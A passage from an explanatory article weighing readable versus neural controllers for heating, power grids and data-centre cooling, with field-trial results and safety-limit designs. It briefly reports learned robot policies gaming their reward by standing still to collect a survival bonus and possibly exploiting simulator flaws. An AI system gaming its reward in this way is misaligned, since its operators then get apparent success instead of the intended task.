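| 69 buses | 5 | 15 | 34 | 50 | 80 |
| 118 buses | 10 | 55 | 20 | 75 | 78 |

(Liu and colleagues write that the error fell "to" 44, 50 and 75 per cent, but their breakdown adds up only if it fell by those amounts.) The last column comes from a second network, which corrects the first network's result within a smaller range of λ = 0.2.

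These percentages make the improvement look larger than it was. The unrestricted network was already close to the ideal after 300 days, and the researchers describe the residual controller's final performance as only slightly better. The gain over the uncorrected optimiser was considerable, but it depends on how wrong the line data were. The data for every line were also wrong by the same factor, whereas real records are probably wrong in less regular ways.

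The experiment also provides little evidence about safety. Liu and colleagues narrowed the range because a network learns more easily when it has fewer actions to explore. Results were best at a λ of about 0.6 on the two smaller feeders and about 0.3 on the largest. At λ = 0.5 the network can move a device by a quarter of its full range in either direction, and the second correction widens this to 35 per cent, which is a lot for a component nobody can interpret. The task also treats every step as separate, on the grounds that inverters respond fast enough for one setting not to affect the next. Mistakes therefore can't build up, so the simulation doesn't test the kind of bound worked out above.

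For every device, an operator of this system could see the optimiser's proposed setting, the correction and its limit, but not the reason for the correction. Even this partial transparency depends on a readable base controller. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026), the base controller is a frozen neural policy, so although the correction is bounded, both it and the base are black boxes.

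### Letting a network tune a PID loop

A network can also influence a loop through its gains. Lakhani and colleagues use one to tune a PID controller on a simulated process with a delay:

1. An engineer supplies a cautious set of gains that is known to be stable. Its total error in a standard test becomes the benchmark.
2. The network proposes new gains, and the loop runs the same test with them.
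3. If the error passes the benchmark before the test is over, a supervisor restores the cautious gains for the remainder.
4. The program updates the network and returns to step 2.

The loop stayed stable throughout the search, and the gains settled quickly. But the supervisor reacts only after error has accumulated, so the method is better suited to processes that can tolerate some poor control than to those where a single overshoot does damage.

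This design can require less trust than any other in this section, because once tuning is finished, the engineer can write down the three gains and switch off the network. The engineer can check those gains with the same stability tests as gains chosen by hand, so it hardly matters that nobody knows why the network produced them.

A PID controller tuned by a neural network is harder to interpret if the network keeps running during operation. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (Ma and Zhang, 2025) describes a network that resets all three gains at every step. An operator can still see the PID formula and the current gains, but not why the proportional gain has just doubled. Because abrupt changes can cause oscillation, Ma and Zhang use a weighted average of the network's recent outputs. They report better stability and tracking than earlier learned tuners.

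Limiting the gains a network may choose, instead of the correction it may add to the action, can prevent a lasting error. In the first example, where a = 1 and b = 0.5, if the network may choose any k between 0.6 and 1, the factor a − bk lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The deviation therefore shrinks towards zero, by at least 30 per cent at every step, whereas an added correction of up to 0.2 could leave a permanent deviation of 0.25 degrees. However, the network's influence grows with the deviation, so it is greatest in an emergency. Its choice of gain changes the action by at most 0.04 when the room is 0.1 degrees off, but by up to 2 when the room is 5 degrees off. The stability calculation also applies only to loops with a single state. An integral term adds another, and switching between gains can then destabilise a loop even if each set of gains is stable by itself.

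Research on robot arms has moved in the same direction. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) uses the network to set the controller's parameters instead of adding to the motors' torque. The network then has fewer numbers to choose, and the permitted set is easier to describe. In an earlier version that added torque corrections, a safety filter's activation rate reached about 70 per cent on arms with many joints. If a filter is active that often, testing the network alone is a poor guide to how the machine will behave.

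### Building physics into the learned part

Engineers can also restrain learning by giving it a structure they already understand. Ordinary MPC uses a model and a cost function that engineers have fitted. Differentiable MPC also calculates how the planned action would change if each parameter in the model or cost function changed slightly. Gradient descent can then adjust these parameters as it would a network's weights. Gnu-RL applies this method to heating and cooling in buildings. It first learns to imitate the existing controller from past records, then continues to adapt while controlling the building.

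What an operator can read depends on the model inside. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, point out that Gnu-RL's model consists of generic matrices without direct physical meaning. They tested a successor, Ibex-RL, whose matrices come from a simple thermal circuit:

C × (rate of change of T) = (T_m − T)/R_m + (T_out − T)/R_out + heating + A × sunshine

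T is the indoor temperature, T_m the temperature of the building's heavy parts and T_out the outdoor temperature. C is the heat capacity, the two R's are resistances to heat flow, and A is the effective area through which the sun heats the house. Including the backup heater's efficiency and three cost weights, the controller has nine learned numbers. A solver still computes each decision, as in any MPC.

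A learned parameter can be easy to read and still be wrong. Ibex-RL estimated R_out for the test house at 1.07 °C per kilowatt, while a separate fit for an ordinary MPC gave 2.04. At 0 °C outdoors and 20 °C indoors, the first value implies a direct heat loss of about 19 kilowatts and the second about 10. The higher loss is partly offset because Ibex-RL also estimated the heavy parts of the house at an implausible 26 °C, which would steadily warm the air. An engineer who looked only at R_out would therefore misjudge the insulation.

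In a month-long trial in an occupied Indiana house, the program updated its numbers every night, and some drifted further. The effective solar area became negative, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house. The cost weight on the heat pump's power fell to zero, which Mulayim and colleagues could not clearly explain. They suspect that the data varied too little and that the thermostat often used different amounts of power from those the program had planned. The negative area still supports using physical structure, because any engineer can see that it is wrong, and the same fault would be much harder to notice in Gnu-RL's matrices. A simple physical check had also helped before the trial. It showed that some versions of the model seriously underestimated how much an hour of full heating would warm the house, even though they predicted temperatures more accurately than the chosen one.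 As a last safeguard, a fixed rule prohibited setpoints below 17 °C.

Physically consistent neural networks keep a large opaque part and guarantee one property of it. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, designed them after an ordinary network, trained on a Swiss apartment's records, predicted higher temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on. Its fit to the training data had been excellent. Their alternative adds two quantities to predict the temperature. A neural network computes the first from sunshine and the time. The second is an energy account E:

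next E = E + a × heating − b × (T − T_out) − c × (T − T_neighbour)

A fourth number, d, replaces a when the system is cooling. (These letters are separate from those in the control loop above.) The network never receives the heating power, so it can't reverse the effect of heating. If a, b and c are positive and b + c is less than 1, more heating now raises every later prediction, including in conditions the training data didn't cover. The proof also applies to the outdoor and neighbouring temperatures, but not to sunshine.

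The constraint reduced accuracy little, and on new data the constrained networks had a lower average error than ordinary ones. The best of them was less accurate than a simple thermal circuit one hour ahead, with an average error of 0.31 °C against 0.19 °C, but more accurate three days ahead, with 0.88 °C against 1.48 °C. Di Natale and colleagues acknowledge that a better physical model might narrow the three-day gap. A version for several connected rooms, in *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022), was 17 to 35 per cent more accurate than other physically consistent methods.

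An operator can read the four numbers but should not treat them as measurements, because they stayed near the researchers' starting guesses and varied with the random seed. Other physics-informed building models offer weaker guarantees. According to Di Natale and colleagues, one by Drgoňa and colleagues constrains its networks so that predicted temperatures can't diverge, and one by Gokhale, Claessens and Develder penalises implausible predictions during training. Neither guarantees that heating always warms the room. All of these are models of the building, not controllers. A neural controller trained on one of them may learn from better physics, but its policy is still unreadable.

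### Can a correction be both small and useful?

Critics of residual control say that it doesn't solve the black-box problem. If d, the limit on the learned correction, is small, the correction can't do much good and can still do harm at the wrong moment, but if d is large enough to matter, the black box again controls the system. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes a similar dilemma in robotics, in which letting a network alter the base controller weakens the base's safety guarantees, while confining the network to simple linear corrections greatly limits how good the result can be.

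A small correction can do harm in a room whose heater is too weak to warm it once it has gone cold. Suppose the schedule sets 22 °C before a frost, just enough to last the night. If a network lowers this by its permitted one degree, the occupants will be cold until morning. The bound on temperature still holds, but it doesn't account for the harm of being slightly too cold at the wrong time. The residual form is also of little use for switching decisions, such as whether to open a circuit breaker, because they can't be adjusted by a small amount.

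Defenders can reply that d can vary with conditions. An engineer can set it to zero before a frost or near a voltage limit, and raise it on mild afternoons, when a mistake does little harm. The limit can also depend on how much correction is needed. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) lets the correction's strength fade unless performance stays poor. However, someone has to know which states are dangerous to set such limits, and a network is most attractive when nobody has that knowledge.

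The better reply is that the correction is recorded. In the same work, a correction that stays large over time indicates a lasting mismatch between the base policy and the machine, and the method then builds the correction into the base policy. If the base policy is readable, an engineer could do this by hand. For example, if the engineer sees in the log that the network adds 0.8 degrees before every frosty night, they can write that into the schedule and reduce d.

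This reply is convincing for plants that tolerate small errors and have adjustable actions, which includes most heating. It is weaker for the voltage study, where the best results needed corrections of 15 to 30 per cent of a device's full range in each direction. The critics are largely right that the network has a great deal of control in that case. But if there is a simple pattern in the log, the engineer may be able to remove the network after a few rounds of improving the schedule.

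## The case for simple controllers without deep learning

An engineer who studies a network's corrections, writes them into the schedule and then removes the network may never have needed it. Some control researchers suspect that many neural controllers are unnecessary in this way. A controller's reported gain depends on the baseline, and these researchers believe developers have too often chosen a fixed schedule or a poorly tuned loop. For the decision trees copied from a network to control home batteries, for instance, the baseline was a rule that ignored electricity prices. The security agencies' advice to consider established technology first is consistent with this view.

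### Linear policies for simulated robots

This argument is based on two results from robotics. In 2017, researchers usually tested reinforcement learning with continuous actions on six simulated bodies, from a swimmer to a humanoid, that had to move forward as fast as possible. Most researchers trained neural networks to control them. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) tried two simpler kinds of policy in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*.

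A linear policy multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each motor. Without the random noise used in training, the linear policies beat the published network score only on the swimmer, but they came within 14 per cent of it on the other five tasks. A radial-basis policy first passes mixtures of the measurements through many sine waves with fixed random settings, then weights the results. These policies beat the networks on five tasks without the noise and three with it. But they are no easier to interpret than the networks, because each is in effect a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random settings.

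The linear policies did less well on a harder task. The simulated walker had always started upright in training, so a small push made it fall and it could not get up. Rajeswaran and colleagues then started it from varied positions, including lying on the ground. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward but walked less efficiently than a neural network, and a large radial-basis policy did best.

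### Augmented random search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the training as well as the policy. Their policy is a matrix M, with a row for each motor and a column for each measurement. Their algorithm, augmented random search (ARS), works as follows:

1. Set every weight in M to zero.
2. Draw a number of random matrices δ with the same shape as M.
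3. For each δ, run the task once with the weights M + νδ and once with M − νδ, where ν is a small number. Record the two returns, r₊ and r₋.
4. Rank the δ's by the better of their two returns, and keep the best b of them.
5. Update the weights with the formula below, and return to step 2.

new M = M + α / (b × σ) × sum of (r₊ − r₋) × δ

Here α sets the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the returns used in the update. In the heated room, one δ might raise the weight on the forecast and lower the weight on the price. If a night costs 3.00 euros with that change and 3.40 with the opposite change, the update moves the weights towards the cheaper version. Late in the humanoid's training, tiny changes could make a good runner fall, and without dividing by σ the steps would have become a thousand times larger than at the start.

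The program also normalises each measurement by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. Without this step, if the outdoor temperature varies by 20 degrees and the price by 0.25 euros, the same change in weight would have 80 times as much effect for temperature as for price. Mania and colleagues could not train the humanoid without normalisation.

| Task | Linear, Rajeswaran and colleagues | Radial-basis, Rajeswaran and colleagues | Published neural network | Linear, best ARS result |
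|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

The last column favors ARS because it gives the best result from all the training settings that Mania and colleagues tried. The network scores also come from a single older algorithm. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer way to train networks, reached about 11,500 on the half-cheetah, while ARS reached 5,024 with the same amount of experience. SAC also did better on the ant, but ARS did better on the hopper and the walker.

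The researchers' knowledge of the task helped too. The standard reward gives the humanoid five points for every step it stays up, so it can earn nearly 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps. ARS tended to produce policies that stood still on tasks with such a bonus, so Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and restored it for scoring.

They describe ARS as at least 15 times more efficient than the fastest competing model-free method (one that learns without a model of the plant). This refers to computing time. Training the humanoid took a median of 16 processor-hours, compared with 240 for the competitor. But it took about 142,600 runs, slightly more than the linear policies of Rajeswaran and colleagues needed. If each run were a day in a real building, training would take 390 years, so ARS depends on a simulator as much as deep reinforcement learning does.

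Because training took little computation, Mania and colleagues could repeat it with 100 random seeds, where most studies used three to six. ARS succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on five of the tasks but only 20 per cent on the walker. Some humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards. In the conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, they conclude that the usual tests make any method, including theirs, look better than it is, and concede that linear policies might be too limited for harder tasks.

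### Why linear feedback suits many loops

Control theory gives a better reason than robot scores to expect simple policies to work. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) bases his case on the linear-quadratic regulator, a problem with a linear plant and a quadratic cost. For a single deviation x and action u, the next deviation is a × x + b × u, and the cost of each step is q × x² + r × u². The weights q and r set how much deviations and control effort matter.

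Suppose that the lowest possible cost from the next step onwards is M times the square of the next deviation. This is true at the last step, where M = q. The total cost of choosing u now is then

q × x² + r × u² + M × (a × x + b × u)²

For any given x, this is a parabola in u. Its lowest point is at

u = −K × x, with K = a × b × M / (r + b² × M)

so the best action is proportional to the deviation. Substituting this action into the total cost gives another multiple of x², and the same argument then applies one step earlier. Over a long horizon, M and K settle at fixed values.

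With a = 1, b = 0.5, q = 1 and r = 0.5, M settles at 2 and K at 1. If the room is 2 degrees too warm, the best action is −2, with a total cost of 8. Actions of −1 or −3 would each give a total cost of 9. Raising r to 3 penalizes control effort more heavily, so K falls to 0.5 and the controller reacts more gently. Random disturbances raise the cost but don't change K. For a plant with many measurements and actions, K becomes a matrix, which standard software can compute from the plant model.

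Real plants are nonlinear, but Recht points out that many are nearly linear over their normal operating range, partly because engineers design them that way. A fan's power, for example, rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A straight line fitted at 70 per cent speed predicts the power at 75 per cent to within 2 per cent, but underestimates the power at full speed by 22 per cent. A loop that holds a temperature, pressure or voltage near its target usually stays within the range where a linear approximation is accurate.

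The cost fits the theory less well because neither the electricity bill nor the comfort penalty is quadratic. The bill is price times energy, and the penalty is zero throughout the comfort band. The theory therefore supports linear feedback more strongly for the loop that regulates the heated room than for the supervisor that picks the setpoint.

### Learning the plant instead of the policy

If a and b are unknown, an engineer can search for K directly, as ARS does, or estimate a and b from data and calculate K. Recht compares these approaches on an idealised data centre with three heat sources, each with its own cooler. Without cooling, any excess temperature grows by at least 1 per cent per step, and some of it spreads to the neighbouring sources. The methods that fitted a model came much closer to optimal performance than the model-free ones, with far less data. In a similar test, Mania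 and colleagues found that calculating K from a fitted model took orders of magnitude less data than ARS.

Fitting a model to little data is also risky, because the program may estimate that a source's excess temperature shrinks by 1 per cent per step when it actually grows by 1 per cent. The controller calculated from that model will hardly cool the source, which will overheat. In Recht's experiment, controllers designed as if the fitted model were exact frequently failed to keep the temperatures stable. His remedy is to estimate how wrong the model could be and choose a controller that works for every plant within that margin.

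### Cooling a Google server floor

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu et al., 2018) describes Google's test of this approach on a real server floor with dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a water valve. The existing hand-tuned PID controllers ran each unit separately, so some units could do little while others ran at full capacity to compensate.

The researchers changed the fans and valves at random for three hours, in small steps and within a safe range. They fitted a linear model to these data to predict temperatures and air pressures 30 seconds ahead. The model uses the last five readings and assumes that each sensor depends only on nearby equipment. Every 30 seconds, an MPC controller then planned the settings of all the units together.

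A model fitted to a week of ordinary operation, without the random changes, had 56 times as much data, but control based on it cost about 7 per cent more. The PID loops had kept conditions so steady that the records contained little information about what a valve or fan does.

With the same targets as the PID controllers, MPC reduced the cost of power and water by 6 per cent. The saving rose to about 9 per cent when MPC directly controlled the air temperature in front of the servers, which the PID loops did not do. However, PID cost less when the servers were lightly loaded and the cooling water was cold, at 95 on the researchers' cost scale against 106 for MPC. Under heavy load with warmer water, PID cost 188 and MPC 129.

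These savings are estimates from a short trial. The same-target comparison covered one day of MPC and a week of PID, and it used only the roughly three-quarters of readings close to the targets. Lazic and colleagues say precise figures would require longer experiments. The trial also didn't test a neural controller. A NIPS reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) asked for a comparison with DeepMind's earlier machine-learning work on Google's cooling, which adjusted a different part of the system. Lazic and colleagues think a neural model might improve control but would probably need more data than a few hours of random changes provide. The trial therefore shows that coordinating the units can save money without deep learning, but it doesn't measure how much a neural network would add.

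### Where simple controllers fall short

A linear policy can still be hard to read. The standard humanoid has 376 measurements and 17 motor commands, so its matrix has 6,392 weights, more than the 4,805 in the neural network for the heated room. Individual weights can also mislead. Suppose two sensors in the same room have weights of −5 and +4.9. If both readings rise by a degree, the action changes by only −0.1, but if the first sensor alone drifts up by a degree, the action changes by −5. Someone who read only the first weight would wrongly conclude that the controller reacts strongly to a warm room. The Google controller is hard to follow because, as in any MPC, a solver computes each decision, here by optimising about 1,200 variables.

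Lazic and colleagues note that linear feedback also stops being optimal when equipment has limits. With a weak heater, for example, feedback from the current temperature acts too late, while MPC can preheat. MPC can also plan around a battery that is nearly full or empty.

On-off choices are harder. A linear rule might output 0.4 for a chiller that can only be on or off, and rounding that to zero or one can give a poor result. MPC can include switches, but 20 switches allow more than a million combinations at every step. Solvers can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but may still be too slow for a grid operator who has to choose a new topology within seconds or minutes.

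The robot scores are weak evidence about such problems. A walking robot repeats much the same cycle, and its fall does not make other robots fall, whereas one overloaded power line can overload the next. Recht suspects that success on these tasks comes more from exploiting the simulator's approximations than from learning to walk. But the same doubts also weaken the case for neural controllers that have succeeded only on these tasks.

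### What has happened to the claim

Later work supports the claim that these robot tasks are easier than researchers had assumed. Wong, de Nobel and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks with Evolution Strategies and Linear Policy Networks*, found linear policies that solved many standard tasks for which deep reinforcement learning needed much larger networks. Some researchers now include a linear policy among their baselines. *A General Control-Theoretic Approach for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does so because the best policy for some test problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, is linear.

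Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed sensor input from the policy. Each joint follows a sine-like wave, and the policy has about a dozen adjustable numbers. Across five simulated robots, it did better than ARS and about as well as networks trained with PPO, but worse than those trained with SAC. The researchers then moved two policies from a simulator to a real four-legged robot. The SAC network's speed fell from 0.81 to 0.04 metres per second, while the wave policy's fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Varying the simulator during training is a common way to prepare a network for real hardware, and the researchers deliberately didn't do this, so a network trained that way might have slowed less. The wave policy also relies on its designers' knowledge that walking is rhythmic.

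Random search tries out different policy weights. In a simple analysis, Bagnell and co-authors (2018) showed that trying out different actions works better when a policy needs more weights than the number of action variables times the number of steps. For a controller that chooses one setpoint every fifteen minutes over a day, the threshold is 96 weights. By this rule, random search suits a short linear formula for the room but not a network with 4,805 weights.

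Grid researchers nevertheless used the search to train neural networks. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) describes an accelerated version of ARS that trains neural policies for load shedding (disconnecting some customers to keep the voltage stable). *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on a parallel version for large grids. Running many simulations at once speeds up the search whether or not the policy is linear.

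## The case for keeping the neural network

Engineers who would keep the neural network accept that simple controllers suit many loops, but they object to requiring simplicity. They judge a controller by how well it runs the plant and how well the safeguards around it prevent damage. If both are good enough, they see no reason to require that people can read it.

### Plants with many settings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a chiller plant that they think hand-written rules don't control well enough. A chiller plant cools water for a large building's air conditioning and releases the heat outdoors, usually through cooling towers. A rule program normally decides which machines run and sets their targets. The best combination depends on the weather, the demand and the condition of the equipment, so it is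 slow and difficult to write rules that come close to it in all conditions. Luo and colleagues, at DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane, built a controller with 12 settings. With only five options for each, it would have about 244 million combinations to choose from every five minutes.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about server rooms in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A room with 11 cooling units has 22 settings (a fan speed and a valve position for each unit), and their controller reads about 80 measurements. Separate PID loops can't coordinate the units. Zhan and colleagues add that the models used in MPC scale poorly and can't capture such complicated behaviour.

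They are right about PID, but the claim about MPC is doubtful, since Lazic and colleagues coordinated dozens of units on a Google server floor with a linear model. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) makes the more modest claim that its learned controller cut energy costs by 8 per cent, about as much as other researchers had reported for MPC, but needed a fraction of the computation while running. That is a reason to prefer learning where a solver is too slow, but it doesn't show that simpler methods waste energy.

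Learned controllers find trade-offs that rule-writers miss. The one in Luo's trials sometimes made the cooling towers work harder than the rules would have, which gave the chillers colder water to release their heat into and saved more power than the towers' extra work used. Critics can reply that anyone could now add this to the rules. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators at Google had already learned from an earlier recommendation system to spread the cooling load across more equipment. Defenders would answer that it is hard to write rules for how much colder to make the water under every combination of weather, load and running machines. Settling this would require rewriting the rules using the network's discoveries and then running both. Luo and colleagues compared their controller only with the existing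 rules.

### What interpretability is for

Some philosophers doubt that interpretability is a sensible requirement. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a paper by Maya Krishnan, who argues that the word is too vague to serve as one. People who ask for an interpretable system may want to understand its output, its inner workings, or the reasons that justify the output. Krishnan points out that a causal account doesn't supply a justification. For example, a list of the neurons that fired in a colleague's brain doesn't explain the colleague's reasons for an answer.

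The same objection applies to trees. The tree for the heated room sets 20 °C when electricity costs more than 0.30 and the room is below 19.5 °C. This fully explains how the tree decides, but not why 0.30 and 19.5 are good thresholds. If the tree is a copy of a network, they were chosen because they matched the network's choices well. An engineer has to supply the justification. A readable policy at least lets the engineer look for one, for example by comparing the price threshold with the electricity tariff. The engineer can't do anything similar with a weight between two hidden units.

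Krishnan also argues that interpretability is a means to other ends, such as trustworthy systems, and that people should pursue those ends by whatever method works. For infrastructure, one such end is preventing servers from overheating, which a hard limit may achieve without anyone reading the policy. Limits help less when operators have to diagnose a fault quickly or explain an outage, which are among the security agencies' main concerns. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

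Lipton's point that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network is also an argument for keeping compact networks. It gives little support to the networks that run real cooling plants, because they are not compact. Luo's controller, for example, combines several networks, each with 62 inputs and 25 outputs.

### The comparison with medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it was effective. Some writers on medical ethics conclude that insisting on readable models harms patients when opaque ones diagnose more accurately. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against the charge that prioritising it is a "lethal prejudice". A defender of neural controllers would make a similar charge against choosing a readable controller that wastes energy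 or lets a grid fail when a neural network would not have.

The comparison with aspirin is weaker than it looks, because engineers understand heat flow and electricity much better than doctors understood aspirin. Engineers can therefore reasonably ask for more than a record of success. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to every medical system that lacks an explanation. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes without anyone's approval is autonomous, so that case may apply to it too.

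Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it undermines a model's reliability in new settings and good joint decisions by clinicians and machines. Both concerns also apply to control. In the taxi experiment by Gross and colleagues, networks that behaved identically on one task differed greatly on a longer one, so success in a trial doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. An operator who can override a network still has to recognise when to do it.

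### Cooling controllers in use

The best evidence for keeping the network comes from cooling systems that have run on one. Every five minutes, the controller in Luo's trials worked as follows:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings, leaving out any that break one of 59 limits on the settings themselves.
2. Have the neural networks predict the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 limited quantities, such as temperatures and flow rates.
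3. Discard every combination that might break one of those 24 limits.
4. Usually choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally try a less certain one to gather data.

In step 3, the controller keeps a combination only if

average prediction + α × disagreement ≤ limit

where the disagreement is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions and α sets the safety margin. Suppose a water temperature must stay at or below 8 °C, α is 1 and the average prediction is 7.6 °C. With a disagreement of 0.3 the combination passes, at 7.9. With a disagreement of 0.5 it fails, at 8.1. The networks therefore have less freedom where they are unsure. The building's own management system then made further checks and could change the settings. Hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run, because that decision has effects for hours.

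The two trials, one at a university campus and one at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic, lasted three months each. The learned controller and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and kept the 24 predicted quantities within their limits about as often as the rules did.

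The comparison was controlled but not independent, because the people who ran it had built the learned controller. Both trials took place between the hot and cold seasons. Savings were smaller in warm weather and under heavy load, when the machines run near full capacity and the controller has few options, so they might be lower in a hot summer.

Companies also report on their own systems. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy, trained in a physics simulator, that sets the airflow into server halls. The trade publication Facilities Dive covers Schneider Electric's trials of room controllers with a built-in AI model.

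| Source | Where and how long | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Two chiller plants, three months each | 9% and 13% of energy | Tuned rules on alternate days |
| Zhan and colleagues | Commercial data centre, 2,000 hours in total | 14–21% of cooling energy | Experiments in normal operation |
| Gamble and Gao | Several Google data centres, nine months | 12%, rising to about 30%, per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control |
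| Meta | One data-centre region, from 2021 | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | Previous control; no trial design given |
| Facilities Dive | Four Canadian buildings, mid-November to late January | 5% on average, up to 15% | Room controllers without AI |

Google's figure could include the effects of other improvements made since the baseline period. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be a form of predictive control. The distinction matters little for readability, since neural networks make the predictions either way.

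Meta's 20 per cent saving may reflect a fairly small change in behaviour. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so about 7 per cent less air would be enough. Engineers might have got much of that saving by turning the old setpoint down, but Meta says the right airflow is hard to calculate with a simple rule because temperatures and pressures in different parts of the building affect one another. By 2024 the company was extending the system to its other existing data centres.

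In 2016 Google reported cutting cooling energy by up to 40 per cent, a figure critics faulted for a lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still treats it as the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at other sites. A review from September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms. More evidence may come from NTT Data and Daikin, which planned to begin a trial in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

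Supporters of simple controllers have field results too. KTH's *Why your building is often too hot or cold* (2026) describes how researchers at the Stockholm university cut heating costs by 8.5 per cent in a building in Uppsala by making the existing controls respond to more than the outdoor temperature. The amount of energy a site would lose by choosing a simpler controller also depends on how efficient the site already is. Google reports that in 2025 its data centres used 9 units of overhead energy, for cooling and everything else, per 100 units of computing. A 30 per cent cut in that overhead would save only about 2.5 per cent of a site's electricity, although that is still a lot of energy at Google's scale.

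### Finding faults without reading the network

Before relying on their networks, Luo and colleagues found that early versions ignored the control settings completely. The historical data came from fixed rules that hardly ever changed some settings, so a network could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone. This was a serious fault despite the good average prediction error, because the controller chooses between settings by comparing their predicted effects.

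The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers and past data led them to expect. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons. The team combined a few dozen such relationships into a score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to install a new model. To correct the fault, they gave each part of the network fewer inputs and accepted a larger average prediction error in some cases. They also stopped training on data from the old rules, although they had about ten times as much of it as other data.

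To defenders of the neural network, this shows that engineers can find a dangerous fault without reading the weights. A program can also repeat the tests whenever the network changes. Luo's controller retrained every day, and no auditor could reread even a modest tree that often. The best reply is that finding this fault in a readable model would not have required a test, because anyone who reads a small tree or formula for energy use can see if it leaves out the number of chillers. The tests also cover only the relationships that engineers thought to include.

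Limits and fallback controllers are the other part of the case for keeping the neural network. Google's system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against one set of limits in the cloud and another at the data centre. If it still breaks a limit, it automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can return to the ordinary control rules at any time.

But people have to write the limits correctly, and Luo and colleagues found this hard because building managers had never needed to state their requirements so exactly. Some limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action, while others prohibited actions that were routine under the old rules. One limit kept a temperature below the value of a nested formula with six other quantities. Anyone who relies on limits instead of a readable policy still has to read the limits, and this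 system had 83 of them.

Long trials also provide limited evidence about rare failures. Zhan and colleagues report no violations in 2,000 hours. If violations happen at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls below 5 per cent when λ exceeds about 3/t. For 2,000 hours, that is 0.0015 per hour, or about 13 violations a year. The trial is strong evidence against a higher rate, but a controller that broke a limit on average once every three months would still have had about a 40 per cent chance of passing. Showing with the same confidence that violations happen less than once a year would take about three years without any. A tree needs an equally long test if testing is the only evidence, but a reader can also check what the tree does in states that the trial never reached.

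### Proving things about the network itself

Formal verification can be applied to neural networks as well as trees. In a common type of network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is a linear formula, and a solver can check it much as it would check one leaf of a tree.

Take the earlier requirement that the setpoint must never be under 20 °C when the room is below 17 °C. Let d be the number of degrees by which the room is below 19 °C, and suppose a tiny network has two hidden units:

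h₁ = max(0, d), h₂ = max(0, d − 1), setpoint = 20 + h₁ − h₂

For rooms between 10 and 17 °C, d lies between 2 and 9. A fast checking method calculates each unit's range separately, giving 2 to 9 for h₁ and 1 to 8 for h₂. Combining the worst values gives a setpoint as low as 20 + 2 − 8 = 14 °C, so this method can't prove the requirement. An exact method uses the fact that both units are above zero throughout this range, so the setpoint is 20 + d − (d − 1), which is always 21 °C, and the requirement holds.

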